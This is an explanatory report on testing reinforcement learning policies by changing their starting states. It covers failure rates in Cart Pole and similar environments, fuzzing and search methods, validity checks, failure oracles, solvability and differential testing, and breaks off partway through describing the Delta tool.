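# Testing Reinforcement Learning Policies by Varying the Starting State

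## What a starting-state test is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network today, for choosing an action based on what the program observes. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, walk on simulated legs and drive simulated cars.

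A policy can score well on average and still fail from a few starting states. To find those states, a tester sets up the world, lets the policy run without interfering, and records whether it fails, then repeats the process from a slightly different starting state. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers have long searched for inputs that crash a program. Finding failures in a policy is hard because a good policy rarely fails and every run takes time.

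### Cart Pole

The standard small example is a balancing problem called Cart Pole. A hinge without a motor joins a pole to a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At every step, the policy pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The aim is to keep the pole upright. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) lists the environments that researchers use most for this kind of testing, and Cart Pole ranks first, with twelve papers using it.

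The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation gives the rules for the version in the Gymnasium collection of environments. The policy earns one point per step. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or when 500 steps have passed, so 500 is a perfect score. Four numbers describe the situation at any moment: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. At the start, the environment draws each of the four at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the cart begins near the middle, almost at rest, with the pole almost vertical.

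Mathematicians call a problem of this shape a Markov decision process. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, builds it from five components:

- S, the set of states. A Cart Pole state is the four numbers above.
- A, the set of actions. Cart Pole has two, left and right.
- R, the reward function, which pays one point per step here.
- P, the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state. It depends only on the present state and action, and that condition is what "Markov" refers to.
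- ρ₀ (rho-nought), the starting-state distribution, which fixes how likely each starting state is.

An episode is one complete run, from the starting state to the end. The return is the sum of the rewards in it, so in Cart Pole the return is simply the number of steps the pole stayed up. Training tries to make the expected return as high as possible. Write V(s) for the expected return of an episode that starts in state s, and J for the expected return overall. Then

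J = E[V(s₀)], with s₀ drawn from ρ₀.

J is thus an average over starting states, weighted by how often ρ₀ produces each one. A group of starts that comes up once in 500 draws can lower a Cart Pole policy's J by at most one point out of 500, even if the pole falls every time.

### One start, one episode, one verdict

A starting-state test consists of one starting state, one episode and one verdict. In Cart Pole, for example, the tester might put the cart at 0.8 with a velocity of 0.25, tilt the pole slightly to the right, and let the policy take over. The verdict is "pass" if the pole is still up after 500 steps and "fail" if the cart runs past 2.4 before then. Testers use the term "oracle" for the rule that turns an episode into a verdict. Cart Pole's oracle is simple, but a failure counts against the policy only if some sequence of pushes from that start would have avoided the failure.

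The tester changes nothing after the first action. Lin and colleagues follow this rule to keep the scenario authentic. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) give a fuller reason in *MDPFuzz*, which introduced the first general fuzzer for such policies. A driving policy responds to a continuous stream of camera frames. If a tester alters one frame in the middle, it no longer fits with its neighbours, and a crash that follows may be one that could not happen on a road. Rearranging the scene before the car moves avoids this problem, because everything afterwards follows from the simulator's physics.

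The "starting state" covers everything the tester sets before the first action. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a parking policy whose starting state has 24 numbers that describe the target slot, the car's initial pose, and which of the other slots hold parked vehicles. It also tests a humanoid robot, whose starting state has 47 numbers that describe its joints, and a self-driving car, whose starting state is the shape of the road. *DreamTest* calls all of these "environment configurations", while other papers call them "initial states" or "initial conditions".

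The verdict need not depend on the starting state alone. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind paper on the subject, wrote a test as

C = c(x, Z),

where x is the starting state, Z stands for all the randomness in the policy and the environment during the run, and C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester chooses x. In their set-up the tester neither controls nor observes Z, so the same start may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. What a start has, strictly speaking, is a probability of failure. It becomes a plain yes or no only when nothing random is left in the run, or when the tester freezes the randomness.

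### Why the average misses failures

Most people evaluate a policy more simply, by running it for a small number of episodes from the ordinary starting-state distribution and reporting the mean. The evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of training algorithms, runs ten episodes by default, according to the library's *Evaluation Helper* page. It returns the mean reward and standard deviation, and any pass mark the user sets applies to the mean. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-language model, typically uses 20 episodes per task in simulation and ten on real robots, and reports the share that succeeded.

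This has two problems. One is that averaging can hide failures that are already in the data. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, point out that infinitely many distributions of return share any given mean, from very steady to very erratic. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, quantify the problem for policies that must keep a "cost" (a running count of unsafe moments) under a budget of 25 per episode. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, which is within budget, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

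That example is made up, but Tetteh and Fleming measured a similar case. Policies from a standard training method called CPO had a mean cost of 19 on a navigation task, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139, so the rest must have averaged under 6. They found this by looking at the worst ten of each policy's 100 episodes instead of the mean.

The 100 episodes may also include none of the policy's failures, in which case examining them more closely does not help. Lin and colleagues trained a Cart Pole policy and ran it from 100,000 random starts. It failed 226 times, a rate of 0.226%, so the chance that a single random episode passes is 0.99774. The chance that 100 random episodes all pass is 0.99774^100, or about 0.80. About four in five evaluators who ran 100 episodes would therefore see no failures. With the library's default of ten episodes, about 98 in 100 would see none.

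The mean return would not reveal the policy's failures either. Every passing episode scores 500, so even if all 226 failures had scored nothing, the mean over the 100,000 episodes would be 498.9. The Farama Foundation sets the reward threshold for Cart Pole, the usual mark of a solved task, at 475. A policy could reach that threshold even if it dropped the pole immediately from one start in twenty.

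Random testing, the baseline for everything else in this field, draws starting states independently from a fixed distribution and runs them one after another. At a failure rate of 226 in 100,000, it needs 100,000 / 226, or about 442, runs on average to find the first failure. The number varies widely, with half of all attempts finding a failure within about 307 runs and one in ten still finding none after 1,000. When Lin and colleagues ran random testing twenty times, the first failure took 491.5 runs on average. This is consistent with the calculated 442, because an average over only twenty repeats can easily be off by 100 runs.

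They did the same count for three other policies, which land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), keep a walking robot on its feet (Humanoid), and drive an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car). The two right-hand columns are calculated from the counts as just described.

| Environment | Failures in 100,000 random starts | Chance that 100 episodes show none | Average runs to the first failure |
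|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 80% | 442 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 85% | 610 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 89% | 893 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 95% | 1,786 |

These rates do not measure how often trained policies fail in general. Lin and colleagues wanted nearly flawless policies to test on, so they repeated the training until they had ones with at least one failure and fewer than 500. A failure rate also means little without the distribution of starting states used to measure it. For Cart Pole, they let the cart begin anywhere within 0.9 of the middle, which is 18 times the default range, and at a velocity of up to 0.3, six times the default. The range for the pole's angle stayed about the same (3 degrees either way), and the range for its angular velocity was a little narrower than the default. The policy might fail less often, or never, from starts drawn from Gymnasium's default distribution.

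Random testing becomes impractical fairly quickly as failures get rarer. Uesato and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be reasonably confident that a failure rate is below ε. One of their humanoid policies, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Xu and colleagues note that a single simulator run can take tens of seconds. At thirty seconds each, 442 runs take under four hours, which is tolerable, but 110,000 runs take 38 days and yield about one failure on average.

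### Searching for failures

Fuzzing uses the results of earlier episodes to choose new starting states. It keeps a collection of starting states, picks one, changes it slightly and runs the policy from the result. If the new episode looks promising, fuzzing adds the changed state to the collection and may pick it later to change again. Pang and colleagues consider an episode promising if the return dropped or the policy passed through states unlike those of earlier episodes.

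Evolutionary search works on a population of starting states. In each generation, it combines and mutates them, runs the policy from each new state, scores the outcomes, and selects which states to carry forward. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop as the typical genetic algorithm. The loop repeats until the test budget runs out.

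Both methods need a measure to guide them, and the return, though the obvious choice, can miss near-failures. In Cart Pole, all passing episodes earn the same 500 points, so a start from which the pole nearly fell scores the same as one from which it never wobbled.

### Two meanings of "seed"

The word "seed" has two meanings in the papers on this topic. In fuzzing, a seed is a test input that the fuzzer keeps and mutates again. Pang and colleagues, for example, describe a "seed corpus" of initial states and a seed's "energy", its priority for the next mutation. In machine learning, a seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws, so that a second run with the same number repeats the first. Lin and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They write that a rival method has to prepare "2,000 seeds" (starting states), and they run all tests "under a fixed random seed" (a number), which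 fixes the randomness that Uesato and colleagues call Z. This report uses "corpus entry" for the first meaning and "random-number seed" for the second.

Starting-state tests are easy to confuse with tests that vary the random-number seed, because the seed often decides the starting state. In Gymnasium, the command that begins a Cart Pole episode accepts a seed and, separately, the lower and upper bounds of the starting range. The bounds set which starts are possible, and the seed determines which one is used. An evaluator who runs a policy "on ten seeds" has therefore also tried ten starting states, probably without thinking of it that way.

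### What the tester can see

Most methods in this field treat the policy as a black box. The tester can set the starting state, run the episode, and observe the states the policy passes through and the rewards it collects, but cannot look inside the policy. Pang and colleagues also assume that the tester cannot access the environment's transition and reward functions and can see only their results. White-box methods use the network's architecture and weights, as Mazouni and colleagues explain.

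The black-box assumption lets one tool test policies built in very different ways, including commercial ones whose makers don't disclose how they work inside. Pang and colleagues tested their tool on policies from reinforcement learning, on others that had learned by imitating an expert, and on a neural-network version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The assumption still requires a simulator that the tester can repeatedly put into any chosen state, which is hard to provide for a physical robot or a car in traffic.

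Methods also differ in how much of the visible record they use. Random testing needs only the verdict, while MDPFuzz also uses the states and rewards. DreamTest needs the log of the policy's own training, which is not part of the visible record. Someone who bought a finished policy may have no way to get that log.

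## How new starting states are generated and checked

A tester first writes the starting state as a list of numbers. The next steps are much the same in every study. The tester sets a range for each number, draws a first batch of starting states at random, alters some of them to get new ones, and throws out any state that the simulator cannot represent or that no policy could survive.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes these steps for the parking task that Xu and colleagues later reused. A start has four parts: the target slot, numbered 1 to 20; the slots that already hold a parked car; the car's heading, as a fraction of a full turn; and its position, between −10 and 10 along one axis and between −5 and 5 along the other. The target slot cannot hold a parked car. Each of the other 19 slots can be full or empty, so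 there are 20 × 2^19, or about 10.5 million, possible layouts, not counting differences in the car's own position and heading.

The simpler version of the tool makes a new starting state by picking one of the four parts at random and changing it. It moves the target by 1 to 20 slots, rotates the car by up to a full turn, shifts the car's coordinates by up to 1, or adds or removes parked cars. If the result breaks a rule, the tool leaves the starting state as it was. Testers call the change a mutation and the changed state a mutant.

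### Which numbers go on the list

For each environment, Pang and colleagues chose which numbers in the starting state to vary. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they vary the position and angle of all 100 vehicles, including the one the policy drives. In ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they vary the positions and speeds of the policy's plane and the other planes. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, they vary the order of flat stretches, stairs, stumps and other terrain.

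In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rebuilt the fuzzer from scratch and added three environments, including Lunar Lander and a taxi game on a grid. The counts in the table come from their study.

| Environment | What the tester sets | Numbers in a start | One mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Positions and angles of 100 vehicles | 406 | Adds noise to positions, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 |
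| Bipedal Walker | Order of the terrain | 15 | Adds a whole number from 0 to 4 to a terrain type |
| ACAS Xu | Positions and speeds of the planes | 4 | Adds small random noise |
| Taxi | Taxi's position, passenger's position, destination | 4 | Changes one of the three |
| Lunar Lander | Sideways and vertical force on the craft | 2 | Adds small random noise |

The more numbers it takes to describe a starting state, the harder it is to search the possible states thoroughly. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped Lunar Lander almost completely by running the policy from four million evenly spaced starting forces between −1,000 and 1,000 on each axis. They estimated the policy's failure rate at about 0.5%. This approach is infeasible for the humanoid robot of Lin and colleagues, whose starting state has 24 position values and 23 velocity values, each within 0.01 of a standing pose. Testing every combination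 of just the highest and lowest values would take 2^47 runs, or about 140 trillion.

Lunar Lander has such a short list because Mazouni and Gotlieb left out the shape of the moon's surface, which is normally part of the starting state. They fixed the simulator's random-number seed, so the landscape never changed. Their map of failures covers only that landscape, and a policy with a weakness on other terrain could pass every test.

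In the CARLA list, the policy's car always starts at rest, because Pang and colleagues wanted every crash to be avoidable and a stationary car can stay where it is. The list therefore misses starting states such as a car already moving fast towards a narrow gap. The policy is tested in that situation only if it drives itself into it.

### Drawing and mutating

The first batch of starting states supplies material for mutation and usually reveals very few failures. Pang and colleagues sampled starting states at random for two hours before each 12-hour fuzzing run, and their reinforcement-learning policy in CARLA crashed once during that sampling.

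A mutation has to be small enough for the mutant to resemble its parent, or it is no different from another random draw. In the parking task, the car shifts by up to 1 unit within a range 20 units wide, so it stays near its original position. But the target can move by up to 20 slots, which can put it anywhere in the car park, so mutating the target is almost the same as choosing a new one at random.

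Some numbers are only labels, so a "small" change to them has no clear meaning. Adding 1 to a terrain type in Bipedal Walker, for example, can turn flat ground into an obstacle. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025), which extends the parking tool, therefore treats each type of value differently. It changes positions and headings using polynomial mutation, which makes small changes more often than large ones, and uses variants of this method for whole numbers, yes-or-no values and categories. It changes the list of parked cars by adding, removing or modifying an entry.

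### Why testers leave the later frames alone

All these mutations happen before the first action, so every later frame is consistent with the frames around it. Pang and colleagues also took a driving policy that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition and measured how much interference it takes to make it crash.

The first test forced a single bad decision two seconds into a drive, changing the steering from almost straight (0.02) to a right turn (0.5). The car straightened out within a few frames. The next test ran the policy 1,000 times from random starts, for ten seconds each at ten decisions a second, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames.

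| Share of decisions forced | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

The car avoided a collision in more than 88 out of 100 runs even when random steering errors replaced half of the policy's decisions. On the same policy, the fuzzer changed only the starting state and found about 162 collisions from 3,477 mutants, a rate of 4.7%. That rate is higher than the one from replacing a tenth of the decisions with random steering errors, and the policy made every decision itself in the fuzzer's runs.

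The comparison somewhat favors start mutation because the fuzzer used earlier results to choose its starts, while the steering errors were random. The errors may also have cancelled out. If their direction was random in each frame, a car with half its decisions forced would have steered hard left about as often as hard right and roughly kept its course. A continuous second of hard left makes up only 10% of the decisions but could be far more dangerous than ten scattered frames. The experiment overrode the policy's actions but did not alter its camera images, so it is stronger evidence that this policy recovers from steering errors than that altering images is a poor way to test.

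A test that varies only the starting state will not include a gust of wind, a failing camera or a pedestrian stepping out after five seconds, unless the simulator happens to produce one. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their fuzzer may miss failures for this reason, and they leave realistic changes along the route to future work.

A tester can find some of these failures by changing the starting state. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so a single shove in mid-episode is equivalent to a new episode that begins just after the shove. The force in Lunar Lander works this way. This approach requires a simulator that can start from the shoved state and a policy that does not rely on memory of earlier frames. Repeated disturbances, such as gusts of wind, require more than a changed starting state.

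Biagiola and Tonella describe another way to reach starting states, used by Tappler and colleagues, who search for a sequence of actions that solves the task and backtrack whenever it reaches an unsafe state. They then replay the sequence up to a state close to an unsafe one and let the policy take over. The simulator's physics produces every state in the sequence, so the scene stays coherent. However, the method tests one environment configuration at a time, while start mutation generates new ones.

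### Checking that a start is valid

The simplest check is a limit on each number in the starting state. In ACAS Xu, Pang and colleagues cap every plane's speed at 1,100 feet per second, which is within the normal range for that system. CARLA itself rejects abnormal starts, and all their mutated starts passed its check. For Bipedal Walker, they keep the first 20 frames of terrain flat so that the robot does not fall at once, and they put a flat stretch between any two obstacles. These rules are meant to guarantee that a good policy could succeed, although proving this for a particular start takes more work.

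A tester also has to decide what to do with a start that fails the check. The parking tool leaves the parent unchanged, which can waste many mutations. A mutation can move the target slot by 1 to 20 slots in either direction, and 21 of these 40 moves end outside the car park, whatever the current slot. Unless the program draws another move, more than half of the attempts to change the target have no effect.

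Bartlett and colleagues instead repair a mutant that breaks the rules. Lin and colleagues used a third approach. One of the rival methods in their comparison kept generating starts outside the permitted range, so they moved each one to the nearest edge of the range. This avoids wasting starts but concentrates tests at the edges. That may help in Cart Pole, where the hardest starts have extreme values. In Mountain Car, the hardest starts are near the bottom of the valley with no speed, so a start moved to the edge is never one of them.

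Rules like these are easy to break by accident. One of the example starting states that Biagiola and Tonella wrote by hand puts the car at 7.5 on an axis they limit to 5. A program would catch this error, but programs can have bugs too. Mazouni and Gotlieb found several in the code for MDPFuzz.

One flaw affected Bipedal Walker. The lines that ensured a mutant differed from its parent were commented out, so about 20% of mutants were identical to their parents. That rate would be consistent with a mutation that adds a random integer from 0 to 4 to a single terrain type, since zero comes up one time in five. Pang and colleagues ran about 6,600 mutants in each 12-hour campaign on Bipedal Walker, so if the flaw was already in the code they used, about 1,300 of those runs tested nothing new.

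An unchanged mutant can also give the fuzzer misleading results, because Bipedal Walker is partly random. Two runs from the same starting state can earn different returns, and the difference looks like an effect of the mutation. Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected this flaw, reran the experiment and saw no effect on the results.

A bug in Coop Navi, an environment where three agents must reach a set of landmarks without colliding, had a larger effect. The code stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulator updates the state as the episode runs, so the corpus filled with final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished. Mutating those states gives very short episodes. With this bug and another one fixed, the fuzzers ran fewer than half as many tests in the same time.

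Mazouni and Gotlieb could reproduce the original Coop Navi findings only with code that still contained at least one of the two bugs, which suggests that the bugs were present in the original experiments. Comparing each corpus entry with the starting state it was supposed to hold would have exposed the problem. A range check alone would have missed it, because agents that have reached their landmarks are in ordinary positions.

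### Training range and test range

A starting state can pass every check and still fall outside what the policy trained on. Biagiola and Tonella rule this out by requiring test starting states to meet the same constraints as training ones. They contrast their approach with earlier work by Ruderman and colleagues, who modified mazes into ones that the training process could not have produced.

By contrast, Lin and colleagues changed the starting bounds of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car in their 2026 study of Prior Random Testing, a method that gives priority to the starts a person would expect to be hardest. In Cart Pole, a random start from their wider range has a probability of about 1/18 of falling within the Farama Foundation's default range for position, 1/6 for velocity and 0.95 for the pole's angle, and it always falls within the default range for angular velocity. Together,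 these probabilities mean that about 0.9% of random starts, or roughly 880 in every 100,000, are within the default range on all four variables.

Lin and colleagues found the failures on the left side of that range, where the cart starts well away from the middle. Some were near −0.9, the edge of the range.

What such a failure shows about the policy depends on its training. If the policy trained on the wider range, it had the chance to learn to handle this start and still failed. If it trained on the default range, it never began an episode at −0.9, but it may well have drifted there, since an episode continues until the cart passes ±2.4. A cart at −0.9 is therefore an ordinary situation, and a policy that cannot handle it has a real weakness. Failure from a start that sets position, velocity, angle and angular velocity all to their limits is less informative, because a policy that balances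 well may never reach that combination by itself.

Lin and colleagues defend their ranges by arguing that every start in them is solvable. They checked the hardest starts and published three more policies for verifying that the failures were avoidable. This supports their claim that the tested policy chose the wrong actions. But solvability does not show whether anyone would need the policy to choose the right actions from those starts.

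A wider range does not always produce more failures. In Lunar Lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb limited the force on each axis to 1,000, while Lin and colleagues allowed up to 1,500, which puts 56% of their range beyond the lower limit. The policy they tested failed from only 0.16% of random starts, compared with about 0.5% for Mazouni and Gotlieb's policy in the narrower range. The difference between the policies evidently affected the failure rate more than the range did.

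When a starting state consists of many numbers, widening each number's range even slightly has a large effect. If a tester extends the range of each of the humanoid's 47 numbers by 10%, only about 1% of random starts, or (1/1.1)^47, still lie entirely within the old range. Xu and colleagues let each number vary by up to 0.03, three times the limit in the other study, so on average 31 of the 47 numbers in one of their starts would fall outside that limit. However, their policy was trained on starts from this wider range, so these starts are routine for it. A sensible limit for one trained policy may be far too wide for another that performs the same task.

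A single failure count over a widened range therefore mixes failures on familiar starts with failures on unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues separate these by testing on starts like those in the training log and building separate test sets for other starts, including parking layouts with target slots the policy had not seen and cars that begin beyond the usual positions. Separating the Cart Pole failures in a similar way would require a new run on the default range. Only about 880 of the existing 100,000 starts fall within that range, and even if its failure rate matched the overall rate, they would include only about two failures, too few to measure the rate properly.

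## How a test decides that the policy failed

Every failure count depends on the oracle the tester chose. The simplest checks for a forbidden event, such as a collision or a fall. Others check for evidence that the policy could have done better. They compare the policy's result with its result from a harder start, the best result any policy could achieve, or the result of a second policy.

### Failure conditions

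A failure condition is a rule that the tester writes before the test and checks against each episode. For Cart Pole, *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the environment's own limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position. In Mountain Car, the policy fails if the car has not reached the hilltop after 200 steps. In Acrobot, the policy must swing a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses a point at every step. The paper sets the limit at a return of −100, so a policy that takes 90 steps passes and one that takes 110 fails, although the environment allows 500.

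A test detects only the failures that its failure condition covers. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on small Atari-style games and counted a failure when the game ended within ten steps of the start. A policy therefore passes if it makes a fatal mistake on step three but doesn't lose until step twelve.

A test can report a failure that no policy could have prevented. A car that begins an episode at full speed a metre from a wall will hit the wall whatever the policy does. A starting state is solvable if some sequence of actions from it avoids failure. A failure is evidence of a bad decision only if the starting state was solvable.

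Checking whether a task is possible can completely change a test's result. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes an agent's errors from failures on impossible tasks. In one of the paper's environments, Lava, an agent must cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. The 10,000 generated tasks ranged from no lava to a grid full of it. The agent, which planned its route using an accurate model of the grid, failed about 6,815 of them, or 68%. AIProbe found no safe route in any of the failed tasks, so none of the failures were the agent's fault.

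Mehta and colleagues then removed lava from the agent's model, and the agent failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks. Its rate of avoidable failures rose from zero to 67%, while its overall failure rate rose only from 68% to about 90%. In the aircraft system ACAS Xu, only about 25 tasks in 10,000 had no solution, so unsolvable tasks would distort a raw failure count much less.

### Showing that a start was solvable

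A tester can establish solvability by arguing from the environment's rules, as Pang and colleagues did when they started the policy's car at rest in CARLA. Such an argument covers every start at once and needs no extra simulation. But as Betten and colleagues point out, restricting the starting states tightly enough takes expert knowledge, and the argument holds only if its assumptions are true. For example, a stationary car is safe only if nothing drives into it.

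Another way to decide that the policy failed is to find a second agent that succeeds from the same start. Betten and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on their best policy in each of four games and collected at least 20,000 failures. They then had 15 strong policies, including the one under test, play from each failing start with the game's randomness fixed. If at least one policy succeeded, they counted the start as solvable. They also measured how often 20 other policies failed from the solvable starts.

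| Game | Failures confirmed as solvable | Average failure rate of 20 other policies on confirmed starts |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% |
| Asterix | 74% | 42% |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% |

A single success proves that a start is solvable, but a start may still be solvable even if all 15 policies fail from it. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the unconfirmed starts are unsolvable. This is plausible for Breakout, where only about a quarter of the other policies fail from a typical confirmed start. If the unconfirmed starts were equally hard, the 14 other policies would almost never all fail from the same one.

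The result for Space Invaders is less clear. If each policy independently had an 88% chance of failing from a solvable start, all 14 would fail about one time in six (0.877^14 ≈ 0.16). The actual probability is probably higher, because the same training script produced all the policies and they are likely to share weaknesses. The 62% of failures that remain unconfirmed may therefore include real mistakes that every available policy makes.

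Biagiola and Tonella used the tested policy itself as the second agent. After further training, their parking policy could reach the target from the starts where it had previously failed, so those starts were solvable.

AIProbe uses a search instead of another trained policy. It estimates how many actions the goal requires, tries random sequences of about that length in the simulator, and backs up whenever one ends in a forbidden state. If none reaches the goal, it runs a breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before longer ones. That search can cover every possibility in a small grid but not in a continuous environment, where Mehta and colleagues stop after an hour and a half per configuration. An "infeasible" result there may only mean that the search ran out of time.

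A search also has an advantage over any policy because it can try an action, see the result and go back, while a policy gets one attempt and must rely on what it observes. The agent whose model lacked lava could have chosen the safe route only by luck. Mehta and colleagues deliberately and correctly count this as an agent error, but the fix is to give the agent better information, since more training with the same information would not help.

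### Comparing a start with an easier version of it

All of these checks need a second solver, but *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) presents one that needs only the policy under test.

The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which software testers use when they do not know a program's correct output but know how two outputs should relate. For example, a flight search with a price limit should never return more flights than the same search without the limit. If it does, the program has a bug, even if nobody knows the correct list.

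The corresponding rule for a policy is that if it succeeds from a harder starting state, it should also succeed from an easier one. Eniser and colleagues call the easier state a relaxation of the harder one. Formally, state t relaxes state s if, for every policy p, there is a policy q that succeeds from t under every random-number seed for which p succeeds from s.

In the Highway game, for example, the policy drives along a two-lane road and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes.

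1. The tester runs the policy from a start with several cars ahead, and it reaches the end of the road.
2. The tester removes one of those cars and runs the policy again with the same random-number seed.
3. This time the policy crashes.

The policy could have avoided the crash by repeating its decisions from the first run and driving through the same gaps. The tester has shown this without knowing the best way to drive in either situation.

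When outcomes are random, the same argument works with probabilities. Write F(s) for the probability that the tested policy fails from s, and F\*(s) for the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. If the policy fails more often from the easier start t, then

F(t) > F(s) ≥ F\*(s) ≥ F\*(t).

The tester observed the first inequality. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the third because t is easier. So F(t) is greater than F\*(t), which means the policy fails from t more often than necessary. If it fails 2% of the time from the harder start and 10% from the easier one, a better policy could lower the 10% by at least 8 percentage points.

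Eniser and colleagues tested this on Highway, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. They made a start easier by removing a car, lowering the moon's surface to give the craft more time, or smoothing the terrain. They collected test states by taking short random walks through each game. For each state where the policy failed, they tried up to 500 harder versions and flagged the original state if the policy passed from any of them. They kept each change small because a policy that fails from one state is unlikely to pass from a much harder one.

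With one fixed random-number seed per state, the method found on average 71 avoidable failures in Highway, 59 in Lunar Lander and 13 in Bipedal Walker. Highway is small enough to compute the true number, which was 80, so the method found almost nine in ten. In Lunar Lander, a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. A plain failure condition would have counted these against the policy. The states in that search were reached by random walks, which may leave the craft in a hopeless position more often than ordinary starts do.

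An action that leads to an avoidable failure under one random-number seed may still be the best choice on average. For example, braking may cause a crash only in the one case where a fast car happens to appear behind. Eniser and colleagues therefore also compared failure probabilities, which they estimated from 50 runs per state. In Lunar Lander, this comparison confirmed 98% of the failures flagged under a fixed seed.

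However, the check can raise false alarms. Suppose that 10% of runs from some state fail unavoidably, and that adding a distant car doesn't change this rate. If the original state fails five times in 50 runs, each harder version has a 43% chance of failing four times or fewer. With up to 500 harder versions, at least one would almost certainly fail less often by chance. The proof assumes exact probabilities, and Eniser and colleagues leave statistical bounds on the estimates to future work.

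The method also misses consistent weaknesses. If a policy fails from a start and from every harder version of it, there is no difference in outcome to detect, even if a good policy would pass from all of them. Someone also has to choose the relaxations and make sure they actually make the problem easier. Removing a car makes Highway easier because the other drivers do not react. In a simulator where they do react, the car behind might speed up into the gap and make the problem harder.

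### Bug states

Researchers in automated planning usually have a formal model of the environment that lists the available actions and their possible outcomes, so they can compare a policy directly with what is achievable. In a framework that Steinmetz and colleagues introduced in 2022, a state is a bug if the policy does worse from it than the best possible policy would, with performance measured by cost. For example, if a delivery takes 12 moves from some state and 10 would have been enough, that state is a bug even though the parcel arrives.

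Proving that a plan has the lowest possible cost can be as hard as the problem the policy was trained to solve. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, ask a simpler question, which is whether the policy can stay safe. They extend the framework to tasks with several possible starting states and to actions with more than one possible outcome. For a policy π, the value of a state s is

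- 1 if s itself is unsafe,
- 0 if s is a goal,
- otherwise, the highest value among the states that could follow the policy's action.

Taking the highest value means assuming the worst outcome every time. A policy is safe from s only if no possible run reaches an unsafe state, and s is safe if at least one policy is safe from it. A bug is therefore a state from which the tested policy can reach an unsafe state but some other policy cannot.

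Finding a bug does not show which decision was bad. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the state 27 steps earlier, when it turned a corner, is also a bug, because the policy goes on to crash even though it could have avoided doing so. Jain and colleagues call a decision a fault if it takes the policy from a safe state to one that may be unsafe. In this example, the fault is the action after which no policy is guaranteed to avoid the wall.

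The test runs the policy from a randomly chosen start and, where an action has several possible outcomes, tends to pick those closest to an unsafe state. If the run becomes unsafe, an oracle works backwards through the states in the run and searches for a safe alternative from each. The fastest search tested, TarjanSafe, looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all safe, then repeats the search from each outcome. It can also limit how many times the alternative departs from the original policy. If one departure is enough, changing a single decision would make the policy safe from the state where the search began.

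Jain and colleagues tested neural-network policies on tasks that included sliding puzzles, balancing a pole and driving a delivery truck. The search confirmed most bugs in a fraction of a second and found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, usually exactly one. A run that goes from a safe start to an unsafe state must contain a fault, so in the remaining 14% either the start was already unsafe or the search did not finish.

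Under the worst-case definition, a start is unsafe if even the best policy has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing from it. An unsafe start cannot be a bug, so the test does not report a policy that crashes from there half the time. The probability comparison of Eniser and colleagues would count that start as a bug if the policy did better from a harder one. The safety test also does not check whether the policy completes its task, so a truck that shuttles back and forth forever without leaving the road counts as safe.

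### A challenger trained on the test log

Most testers have no formal model of the environment, and the best achievable return is unknown. He and colleagues get around this with a tool called Delta, which trains a second policy, the challenger, and looks for starts where it earns more than the policy under test. Software testers call this kind of comparison between two programs differential testing. Delta works as follows:

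1. It tests the policy for two hours with CureFuzz, an existing fuzzer that searches for crashes, and logs every state, action and reward.
2. It trains the challenger on this log by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded episodes without running the environment.
3. For another two hours, it mutates starting states and runs both policies from each one.
4. It flags a start if R(challenger) > R(policy) + δ, where R is the return and δ is a threshold chosen by the tester.

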